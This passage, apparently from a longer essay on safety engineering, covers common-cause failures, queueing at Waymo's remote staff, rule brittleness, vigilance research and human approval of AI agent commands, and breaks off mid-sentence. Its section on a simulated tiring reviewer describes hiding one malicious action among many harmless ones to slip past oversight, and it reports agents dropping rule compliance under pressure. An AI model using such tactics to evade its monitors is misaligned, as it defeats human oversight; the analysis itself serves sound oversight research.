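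Now suppose that some share b of each generator's failures strikes both, perhaps because they draw on the same contaminated fuel. The formula that exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, uses for this case adds a second term for the shared failures:

Probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − b)LT)²/3 + bLT/2

The first term covers separate breakdowns that happen to overlap. The second has the same form as the formula for a single generator, because two generators protect no better than one against a shared cause. With b = 0.1, the terms are 0.00011 and 0.001, which add up to about 0.0011. The second generator now improves reliability about ninefold instead of 75-fold.

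| | Tested every year | Untested for five years |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Two, fully independent | 0.00013 | 0.0033 |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | 0.0011 | 0.0077 |

These figures are averages over the whole interval. By the end of five years without a test, the chance that both generators are broken has risen to about 0.018.

With yearly tests, shared failures contribute more to the result than overlapping separate breakdowns once b exceeds about 1.3%. A third identical generator would nearly eliminate the first term but leave the second at 0.001, so the total would fall only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. This simple version assumes that a shared cause always disables every generator. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* describes a refinement that multiplies the shared term by a factor based on the number of components and how many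 must work.

To lower b, a company has to make its backups different from each other. In its guidance on control systems, HSE recommends different technologies, physical separation and independent power supplies. It also warns that protections that have to do something, such as pumping in emergency cooling, depend more on utilities than those that only cut the power or close off part of the plant. Estimating b is the hardest part. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives values of b for the petroleum industry, derived from operating experience. A company that uses one AI agent to check another probably has no comparable record. If both agents run on the same model, they may well share much more than a tenth of their failures.

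The formula applies only loosely to a manual procedure, with a drill counted as the test. It assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and that each test finds every fault and leads to a repair. But people's skills fade gradually, and a drill on a quiet day may not reveal what they have lost. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish sudden shocks, which disable several components at once, from stress such as heat or vibration, which wears them out over time. Lack of practice resembles stress, because it weakens a whole team over the same months.

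The formula covers backups that had already failed before anyone needed them, but not protections disrupted by the event that creates the demand. In San Francisco, the power cut both created the demand and disrupted the protections, and a test the day before might not have revealed that this could happen. An analyst therefore has to treat crises separately, as in the calculation with 10 demands a year, and cannot rely on a larger b to account for them.

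### A queue that outgrows its staff

Even a monitor that is always right fails to protect anyone if its answers come too late. The Waymo backlog in San Francisco was an example, and a hypothetical fleet can show how such a queue develops.

The fleet has 1,000 vehicles and 12 remote staff, who take an average of 30 seconds to answer each request and so can answer 24 requests a minute between them. On a normal day each vehicle sends one request an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute and keeps the staff busy 69% of the time. If requests arrive at random and answer times follow an exponential distribution, the Erlang formula that call centres use for staffing gives an average wait of under two seconds. The team therefore appears to have spare capacity on a normal day.

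Then an event across the city causes each vehicle to send three requests an hour. Requests arrive at 50 a minute and the staff still answer 24, so the queue grows by 26 a minute. After ten minutes, about 260 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait about 11 minutes. The number of requests has only tripled, but the wait has gone from seconds to minutes and keeps growing. The staff fall further behind whenever the rate is above 1.44 requests per vehicle an hour.

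This calculation assumes that waiting vehicles keep sending new requests at the same rate, but a vehicle that has stopped to wait for an answer would normally not ask again. Allowing for this, about 205 vehicles are waiting after ten minutes, and the newest waits about eight and a half minutes. The queue stops growing at about 520 vehicles, because so few are still driving and sending requests. By then, over half the fleet is standing still and each vehicle waits almost 22 minutes for every answer. This correction could underestimate the queue, since stopped vehicles may block others and cause extra requests.

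Recovery takes longer than the surge. On the simpler assumption, if requests return to normal after ten minutes, the staff can answer only about seven more requests a minute than arrive, so they need another 35 minutes to clear the 260 that are waiting. If the company stops all new requests at that point, they can clear the queue in 11 minutes. If it stops them after five minutes, the queue is half as long. This supports Koopman's argument that Waymo should have suspended its service earlier, although clearing a queue of requests is easier than clearing a blocked street.

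Hiring for the surge would be expensive. The company would need 25 staff just to keep pace with three requests per vehicle an hour, and 36 to keep the workload as comfortable as on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests is usually cheaper, for example by letting one answer apply to every vehicle in the affected area. HSE similarly advises that control rooms should not present more alarms than operators can act on, or should at least rank them so that the most important get attention first. Ranking shortens the wait for urgent cases, but it doesn't change the average wait when every answer takes equally long.

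Staff under pressure may also answer faster. At 15 seconds each, the 12 workers could answer 48 requests a minute, and only about 20 would be waiting after ten minutes. The short queue would look healthy to a manager, but workers would be spending half as long on each decision, so the company might only have reduced delays by accepting more careless answers.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

The same problem arises when an AI agent needs approval for its commands. A screening system scores each command for risk and refers those above a threshold to a person. A low threshold shows the person more of the dangerous commands, but if every referral makes the person less attentive, it can also let more danger through. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, set out to find where that happens.

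Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, wrote and labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, with many deliberately difficult cases among them. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups together as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model, Anthropic's Haiku, scored the rest from 0 to 100. The simulated reviewer's reliability, r, was the chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews:

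r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action they review until they reach their capacity, C. Each review beyond C lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20% after 40 more reviews. Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the screening system allowed them or the tired reviewer approved them.

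| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best referral rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring everything did worse at all three capacities, and the formula explains why. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions catches every dangerous action among the first 25, misses an average of 41% of those in the next 40 and misses 80% of those in the last 60. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, about 52% would get through. Turan's figure is 57%, probably because somewhat more of them came late in the list. Referring a safe action gains nothing and moves every later action one place down the list, where the reviewer is less likely to catch a dangerous one. Leaving out the actions with the lowest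 scores therefore helps, even though a few dangerous ones then get through without review.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated such an attack with a capacity of 25. With a strict screening system that referred 88% of routine actions, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones, and up to about 80% of the time after more. With a looser system that referred 26% of routine actions, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 the looser system did no better than the strict one. These results seem to assume that the screening system always refers the malicious action, which becomes less certain as the threshold rises.

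Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, and he acknowledges that the result follows directly from the formula and that the formula's shape has not been fitted to real people. When he left fatigue out and gave a missed action of the worst kind 50 times the weight of a false alarm, the best policy was to refer almost everything. How fast reliability declines matters just as much. If it fell by 0.2 percentage points per review instead of two, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still catch 80% of dangerous actions at the 125th review. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, that reviewer would miss about 8% of them overall. Referring everything would then beat any threshold at which the screening system alone let more than 8% through.

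Other simplifications bias the results in different directions. Turan points out that a fresh reviewer in his model never makes a mistake, so real people would let more through. But the simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue. The formula counts reviews without regard to when they happen, so 125 requests in an hour tire the reviewer as much as 125 spread over a month. Two-thirds of the actions in the set were also dangerous, far more than an engineer would normally see. If dangerous actions were rarer, most referrals would be harmless, which would strengthen the case for referring fewer. However, the reviewer might also come to expect nothing to be wrong, and the formula does not include that effect.

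Turan also reports that three reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The reviewers were AI personas that he had set up, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Some of this disagreement came from the different attitudes to risk he had given them, so the figure is weak evidence of how much human engineers would disagree.

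The model is most useful as a plan for measurement. A company could mix known dangerous commands into its engineers' approval requests, record how many the engineers catch early and late in a shift, and fit its own curve. Turan proposes a human study of this kind as the next step. Until someone carries one out, a referral rate of 64% or 72% is no more reliable than the slope of 0.02 used to calculate it.

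## Tests of rules outside the conditions they were written for

Safety calculations require failure rates as inputs. Testers can estimate a rule's failure rate by running it in conditions its designers did not have in mind and counting the failures, but what they learn depends on how the rule fails and whether anyone can detect the failure.

### How rules break

Automated systems sometimes have to apply rules to cases nobody foresaw. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop. The cars could detect the water, so they presumably lacked a suitable rule for responding to it at speed.

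A rule can also work as written but lead to the wrong action because its input is false. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

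Two sensible rules can conflict. Waymo's cars have one rule to stop for school buses and another to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that in autumn 2025 some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove past the bus's extended stop arm.

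Following a rule literally can defeat its purpose. If an airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets, an AI agent could cancel such a ticket and book another for the date the customer wants. The customer would then get the change that the airline meant to refuse.

Finally, a rule can stay in place after the conditions it was written for have changed, as Waymo's confirmation step did when the fleet grew. These causes can overlap. The feature that made cars give way to priority vehicles was harmless around school buses until Waymo changed another part of the software. The school bus failure therefore involved both a conflict between rules and a rule whose conditions had changed.

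### Thresholds, classifiers and instructions

A shop could automate its refunds with a rule that pays every claim up to £100 and rejects the rest. A customer owed £101 would get nothing, while a cheat who split a false £300 claim into three £100 claims would be paid. Both failures are easy to find, because anyone can read the rule and the same claim always gets the same result.

The shop could instead train a classifier on past claims and pay those with a low fraud score. If the shop then began selling a different kind of product, the scores might become less accurate without any error message. Reading the classifier's code would not reveal this, so staff would have to check a sample of its decisions, including paid claims, against what later turned out to be true.

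Or the shop could instruct an AI agent to pay reasonable claims. The agent might handle both the £101 claim and the split claim sensibly, but it might also interpret "reasonable" differently from one day to the next. Anyone can read the instruction without being able to predict what the agent will decide, and the agent may give a plausible explanation for a wrong decision. Testers have to run the same case several times to find this kind of failure.

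Of these three, the threshold best fits the usual idea of brittleness because it fails abruptly. Classifiers and written instructions can fail more gradually, so staff are less likely to notice.

### Following a company's policy

The best-known tests of written instructions come from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI agent a company policy and tools for reading and changing a database, while a second language model plays a customer. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail tasks include returns, exchanges and changes of address, and the agent has 15 tools and a database of 1,000 orders. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state an annotator marked as correct.

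GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. In retail it solved fewer than a quarter of them in all eight of eight runs. The second figure uses a measure called pass^k, which counts a task only if the agent solves it in every one of k runs. If an agent has succeeded in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs scores 75% for a single run, but only 15/70, or 21%, for four runs. The benchmark averages this over all tasks.

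How far the score falls with repetition depends on whether the agent fails the same tasks each time. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others scores 60% however often testers repeat them. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task would solve only about 13% of them (0.6⁴) in all four of four runs. Both score about 60% in a single run, but the second would give different answers to customers with identical requests.

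Agents have improved greatly since 2024. Sierra's 2026 edition, *τ³-Bench*, reports that text agents that reason before answering score about 85% on the customer-service tasks also used to test voice agents. Sierra therefore added a harder test, in which a bank's customer-support agent has to search 698 internal documents for the policy that applies. To resolve a disputed payment, for instance, the agent may need to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

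*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the best model completed about 25% of the banking tasks in a single run, and that reliability fell sharply over repeated runs. When Sierra gave models the exact documents they needed, the best result was still 40%, so poor searching explained only part of the failure. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own evaluations, has since listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The best score has roughly doubled within the year, if the two test set-ups are comparable, but these models still fail about half of the tasks.

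Sierra also tested agents with customers who speak instead of typing, which is closer to a change of conditions. Text models without a reasoning step score about 54%. Voice agents score 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. Many failures start with a wrong input. For example, an agent that mishears one letter of a name cannot confirm the caller's identity, so the steps that follow fail too.

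An agent can break a procedure and still leave the database in the correct final state. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, distinguish forbidden actions from omitted steps, such as failing to check a customer's identity. If the customer is genuine, skipping the check doesn't change the records that the benchmark compares. Newer tests therefore examine every step. *MANTRA* (2026) converts written manuals into checks that a program can apply, and supplies 285 tests in six fields. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) reports that agents under pressure, for example from claims of urgency or authority, often kept completing tasks while their compliance with the rules dropped sharply, which a company that measured only completed tasks would miss.

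A newer model can follow procedures less well than the one it replaces. *SOP-Bench* (2025) contains more than 2,000 tasks based on procedures that experts wrote for 12 fields, including health care and logistics. In one of its two set-ups, Anthropic's Claude 4 models did better than the later Claude 4.5 models. A company that replaces its model should therefore test its instructions again, even if they have not changed.

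### Can a capable model supply the missing judgement?

A model that understands why a rule exists can apply it sensibly to cases its writer never considered, as a good employee would. The rising scores support this to some extent, and no simple threshold could resolve a disputed payment at all. But capable models do not eliminate brittleness, because a model can work out the right answer from a policy only if the policy implies one.

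*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) searched the airline and retail policies in the second edition of τ-bench for places where a competent agent could defend more than one action. It found 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. For example, the airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any passenger upgrade to a better cabin. It does not specify whether a passenger who has upgraded may then change the flight.

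Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such gaps. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its runs on those tasks and 65% on the others. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 did worse than GPT-5 on the ordinary tasks but scored only about five percentage points lower on the ambiguous ones. GPT-5's greater capability therefore gave it no advantage where the policy was unclear. The evidence is thin because it comes from seven tasks and three models from 2025, and Cao confirmed the gaps by examining tasks that agents had failed. A low score on these tasks also shows only that the agent disagreed with the annotator, whose interpretation may have been no better.

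Disagreement between runs of the same model matters more to a company, because a customer who got the worse answer could ask again. Mistral succeeded in 36% of its runs on the seven tasks but did not solve any of them in all four runs. On one task, GPT-5 read a list of conditions as limiting all cancellations in one run and only refunds in another. People also had trouble with the same clauses. When Sierra revised the benchmark, it allowed a passenger to upgrade and then change the flight in one task but not in another, without changing the policy's wording.

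Even with better interpretation, an agent may not apply the rules it understands. *PolicyGuard* (2026) added a second copy of the same model to check each action against the airline policy. This raised the share of tasks solved in all four runs by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and six for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since the checker was no more capable than the agent, at least some of the original failures must have come from failing to apply rules that the model could understand.

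The two gaps in the retail policy caused no failures because the tools closed them. Once an agent has modified an order, the software refuses any second modification, however the agent interprets the policy. That makes the outcome predictable, but it blocks a customer who wants to correct an honest mistake. Similarly, a fixed ban on passing an extended stop arm would have prevented Waymo's cars from driving on to get out of the way, but it would hold a car in place when a police officer waved it through. Fixed checks are the better choice where a wrong action could do serious harm and software can reliably detect the condition. Elsewhere, a company may reasonably accept some inconsistency in return for fewer pointless refusals.

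### A sepsis alert in different hospitals

Hospitals have tested a learned classifier on a much larger scale. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

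In the best-known outside test, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and its alert missed about two-thirds of sepsis patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside studies. One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions were partly based on that suspicion.

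Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems while the old version silently scored the same patients. The new version was better at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

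But the score needed to catch the same share of sepsis cases still varied between hospitals. To catch 60%, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert at 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Michigan would miss more cases if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get more false alarms if it used Michigan's. Even at Michigan's own threshold, most alerts are false alarms. Of every 1,000 encounters there, about 41 involve sepsis. The alert flags 25 of these, along with about 163 that don't involve sepsis.

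On Epic's advice, these results also exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The model sends no alert when it gives a septic patient a low score, so hospital staff discover the miss only if they compare old scores with diagnoses. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the model's original version.

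### Waymo's repair of its school-bus rule

Waymo found and repaired a broken rule for how its cars handle school buses. The problem began with a software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict the behaviour of other road users, and this brought the school bus rule into conflict with the rule about priority vehicles.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that moving out of the way no longer took precedence over staying stopped. It registered the change as a recall in December and reported that the behaviour had caused no collisions.

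On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin school district that the updates were in place. The district, which has cameras on all its buses, counted five more violations in the next two weeks, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of these may have involved cars that Waymo had not yet updated. The district told CBS News that it had asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school, and that Waymo had refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

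In early December, Austin ISD lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests. Waymo cars illegally passed school buses again on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing the total number of violations for the school year to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

The repair could not have prevented the 12 January violation, because the remote worker's wrong answer caused it. The original defect also did not explain every earlier violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, while Austin alone had counted 20 by 1 December.

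NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the repair (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). This does not show that violations became more frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the repair and the inquiry. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, though schools were on holiday for part of that time. To judge the repair, NHTSA would need to know the cause of each violation and the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the repair.

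Austin's police compared Waymo unfavourably with human drivers, about 98% of whom got no second citation that term after their first. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a whole fleet meets far more buses than any one driver. Human drivers also broke the law often, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But a fined driver may learn from the mistake, whereas every car in a fleet can repeat it until the company changes the software.

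### Rare conditions

The car-park test in Austin was too small to find a rare failure. If a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The encounters also need to include the traffic, light and road layout that trigger the fault.

Benchmarks for AI agents have the same limitation. Suppose an agent completes 200 different tasks without a failure. By a standard statistical approximation, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, a company that handles 10,000 requests a day would have 150 failures a day. This bound holds only if the tasks resemble a random sample of real requests. Repeating 50 tasks four times also gives 200 runs, but it tests only 50 situations, all of which the benchmark's designers anticipated.

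Errors in the tests can also hide rare failures. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. A test with that many flawed tasks cannot distinguish an agent that fails once in 100 requests from one that fails once in 1,000.

Most of these benchmarks also run one agent on one task at a time, so they can't measure how many failures would occur together in real operations. If a Waymo car had driven past a school bus in such a test, the testers would have recorded one failure, although 3,067 cars were running the same software.

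## Experiments on people who monitor automation

A monitor is supposed to notice when a rule fails. Turan only assumed that his simulated reviewer would tire, but psychologists since the 1940s have measured declines in how well real people monitor, and have found several causes. People miss more as a watch goes on, when what they are looking for is rare, when the automation performs steadily, and when it has taken over more of the work. A manager who confuses these causes may shorten shifts when the real problem is that failures are rare.

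### The length of the watch

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In his "clock test", a pointer moved round a dial in steps and occasionally made a double step, which the watcher had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

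The evidence behind Bainbridge's half-hour limit shows a moderate decline in detection. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to a little over 50%. Even at the start, the watchers missed about 15% to 30% of the signals.

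Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

### Seeing less or reporting less

A watcher who stops reporting signals may no longer be able to tell them from harmless events, or may have become less willing to say "yes" when in doubt. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. Sensitivity, written d′, is

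d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of signals the watcher reports, F is the share of harmless events the watcher wrongly reports, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

Suppose a watcher at first reports 90% of signals and 10% of harmless events, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. An hour later the watcher reports only 70% of signals. If false alarms have fallen to 2%, d′ is still about 2.6, so the watcher can distinguish signals as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting them. If false alarms are still at 10%, d′ has fallen to about 1.8, so the watcher has become worse at telling signals from harmless events.

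Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to greater caution about reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity, meaning that watchers became less able to tell signals from other events. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks, with an average effect of 0.73 standard deviations.

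That result may partly reflect how researchers measure sensitivity. In many experiments people make almost no false alarms, so the number can hardly fall further, and growing caution looks like lost sensitivity. David Thomson and colleagues showed this in 2016 by asking people to pick out four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group they added lures, such as creatures without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to four-legged animals and lures, people had become more cautious but their sensitivity had not changed.

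Klein and Feltmate think Thomson's team ignored much of the earlier evidence, and they reject the idea that sensitivity never falls. In a 2021 experiment that varied the strength of the signals, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found that sensitivity fell and that people became more cautious and had more lapses, in which they did not respond at all. Other researchers who applied the same method to a larger set of data found evidence for lapses but not for lost sensitivity.

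The reason a monitor misses a fault affects what an operator should do about it. A clearer display helps a monitor who can't tell a fault from normal running, but not one who has looked away. Caution about reporting faults may even be reasonable. In 1978 Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that watchers at first expect more signals than there are, then learn the true rate and report less often to match it.

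### Rare signals

If people adjust to the true rate of signals, they should miss a larger share of them when they are rare, even during a short watch. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this with simulated baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 1,000 bags, that would be 35 of 500 targets missed at the higher rate and 3 of 10 at the lower. This fits Bainbridge's prediction about automation that rarely fails.

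Baggage screening differs from Mackworth's clock because the picture stays on the screen until the screener decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this distinction and notes that breast screening, where there are three or four cancers per 1,000 women, works the same way. The screener can look for as long as necessary but often stops too early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people searching for rare targets looked at fewer objects, answered "absent" sooner and became less willing to report a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* suggests that people who press the "absent" key hundreds of times may also miss targets because they sometimes press it before they have finished looking.

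Experience does not protect people from this effect. Researchers have found it in trained radiologists, American airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Targets are also rarer at work than in most experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

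Wolfe's team tried seven ways to reduce the misses, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, worked. The bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that they made people more willing to report a target but not much better at recognising one.

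An engineer who approves an AI agent's commands is in a position like a baggage screener's. Each command waits on the screen for a decision, and nearly all are harmless. But understanding what a command would do is harder than recognising a knife, so the 30% miss rate is not an estimate of the share of dangerous commands engineers would miss.

### Automation that behaves steadily

Baggage screeners search every bag themselves. A monitor of automation watches something that is already doing the job, often while busy with other work.

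Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one.

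When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied, so the length of the watch is unlikely to explain the missed failures. More plausibly, people with other work turned their attention away from the automated task, and changes in the system's performance drew it back.

Complacency is harder to establish, because missed failures alone do not prove that anyone checked too little. A pilot with two other tasks may sensibly glance only occasionally at a display that seldom needs attention, and will then miss some failures. To prove complacency, researchers would have to record how often people looked and calculate how often they should have looked.

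A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found the effect in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. The review also covers a related error, automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either.

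### How much the automation does

Other studies vary how much work people hand over to a machine. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on later stages of a task, which run from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It also rises when the machine does more within one stage.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. With more automation, people did better in routine operation and had less work, but they understood less of what was going on and did worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. A program that highlights unusual readings would therefore leave a doctor better prepared for its failure than one that recommends the dose.

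The engineer David Kaber objected that individual experiments in this field give inconsistent results. Wickens replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that researchers could address some of his concerns by simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others.

Jamieson and Skraaning consider the choice of the 18 studies reasonable but doubt that the results predict what happens in complex work. Following Perrow, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study complex work directly and draw their principles from it. Their objection is strongest where operators have years of experience and colleagues to consult, which participants in a short experiment lack. But they offer no alternative prediction, and their objection is no reason for an operator to assume that the trade-off is absent.

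Evidence on partly automated cars is also mixed. According to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and others did not.

### Programmers checking an AI agent's code

Coding agents are highly automated by this measure because they both choose and make changes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described checking a system's work at first but stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

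In the main experiment, 36 people who knew Python completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible defect, so the automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. For 34 of the 43 they did not resolve, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they were right.

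Very few of these failures came from not checking at all. In one task, the code for a customer's running bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The 43 unresolved defects break down as follows:

| How the participant's check ended | Unresolved defects |
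|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general terms, such as by running an example again | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Programming knowledge appeared to help. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

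Participants also spent longer on the tasks in which they resolved the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on the others. These times include fixing any defect they found, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the second round, they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They targeted their checks better and understood the results more often, though they did not check more frequently. Some had begun to suspect a trap, which programmers at work would have less reason to do.

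Seeing a visible failure may also have made participants more careful only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this only suggestive because those 11 results came from just six people. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with the share of defects resolved ranging from 8% in one task to 75% in the billing task.

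A broader comparison showed no benefit from having seen a failure. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and a reported 40% of those that came after it, although the paper's counts for the second group, 12 and 1 out of 35, add up to 37%. This comparison is weak too, because by the second round everyone had seen a visible failure in the first.

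### One dangerous command

Programmers in that study had time to test finished code. An engineer who approves an agent's commands one at a time decides more quickly, and Anthropic tested these decisions on a much larger scale. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results and announces that a screening system will replace most approval requests in the company's coding agent.

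A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At some point in each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's screening system blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

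Anthropic also states how many commands only one of them blocked, which is enough to complete the table:

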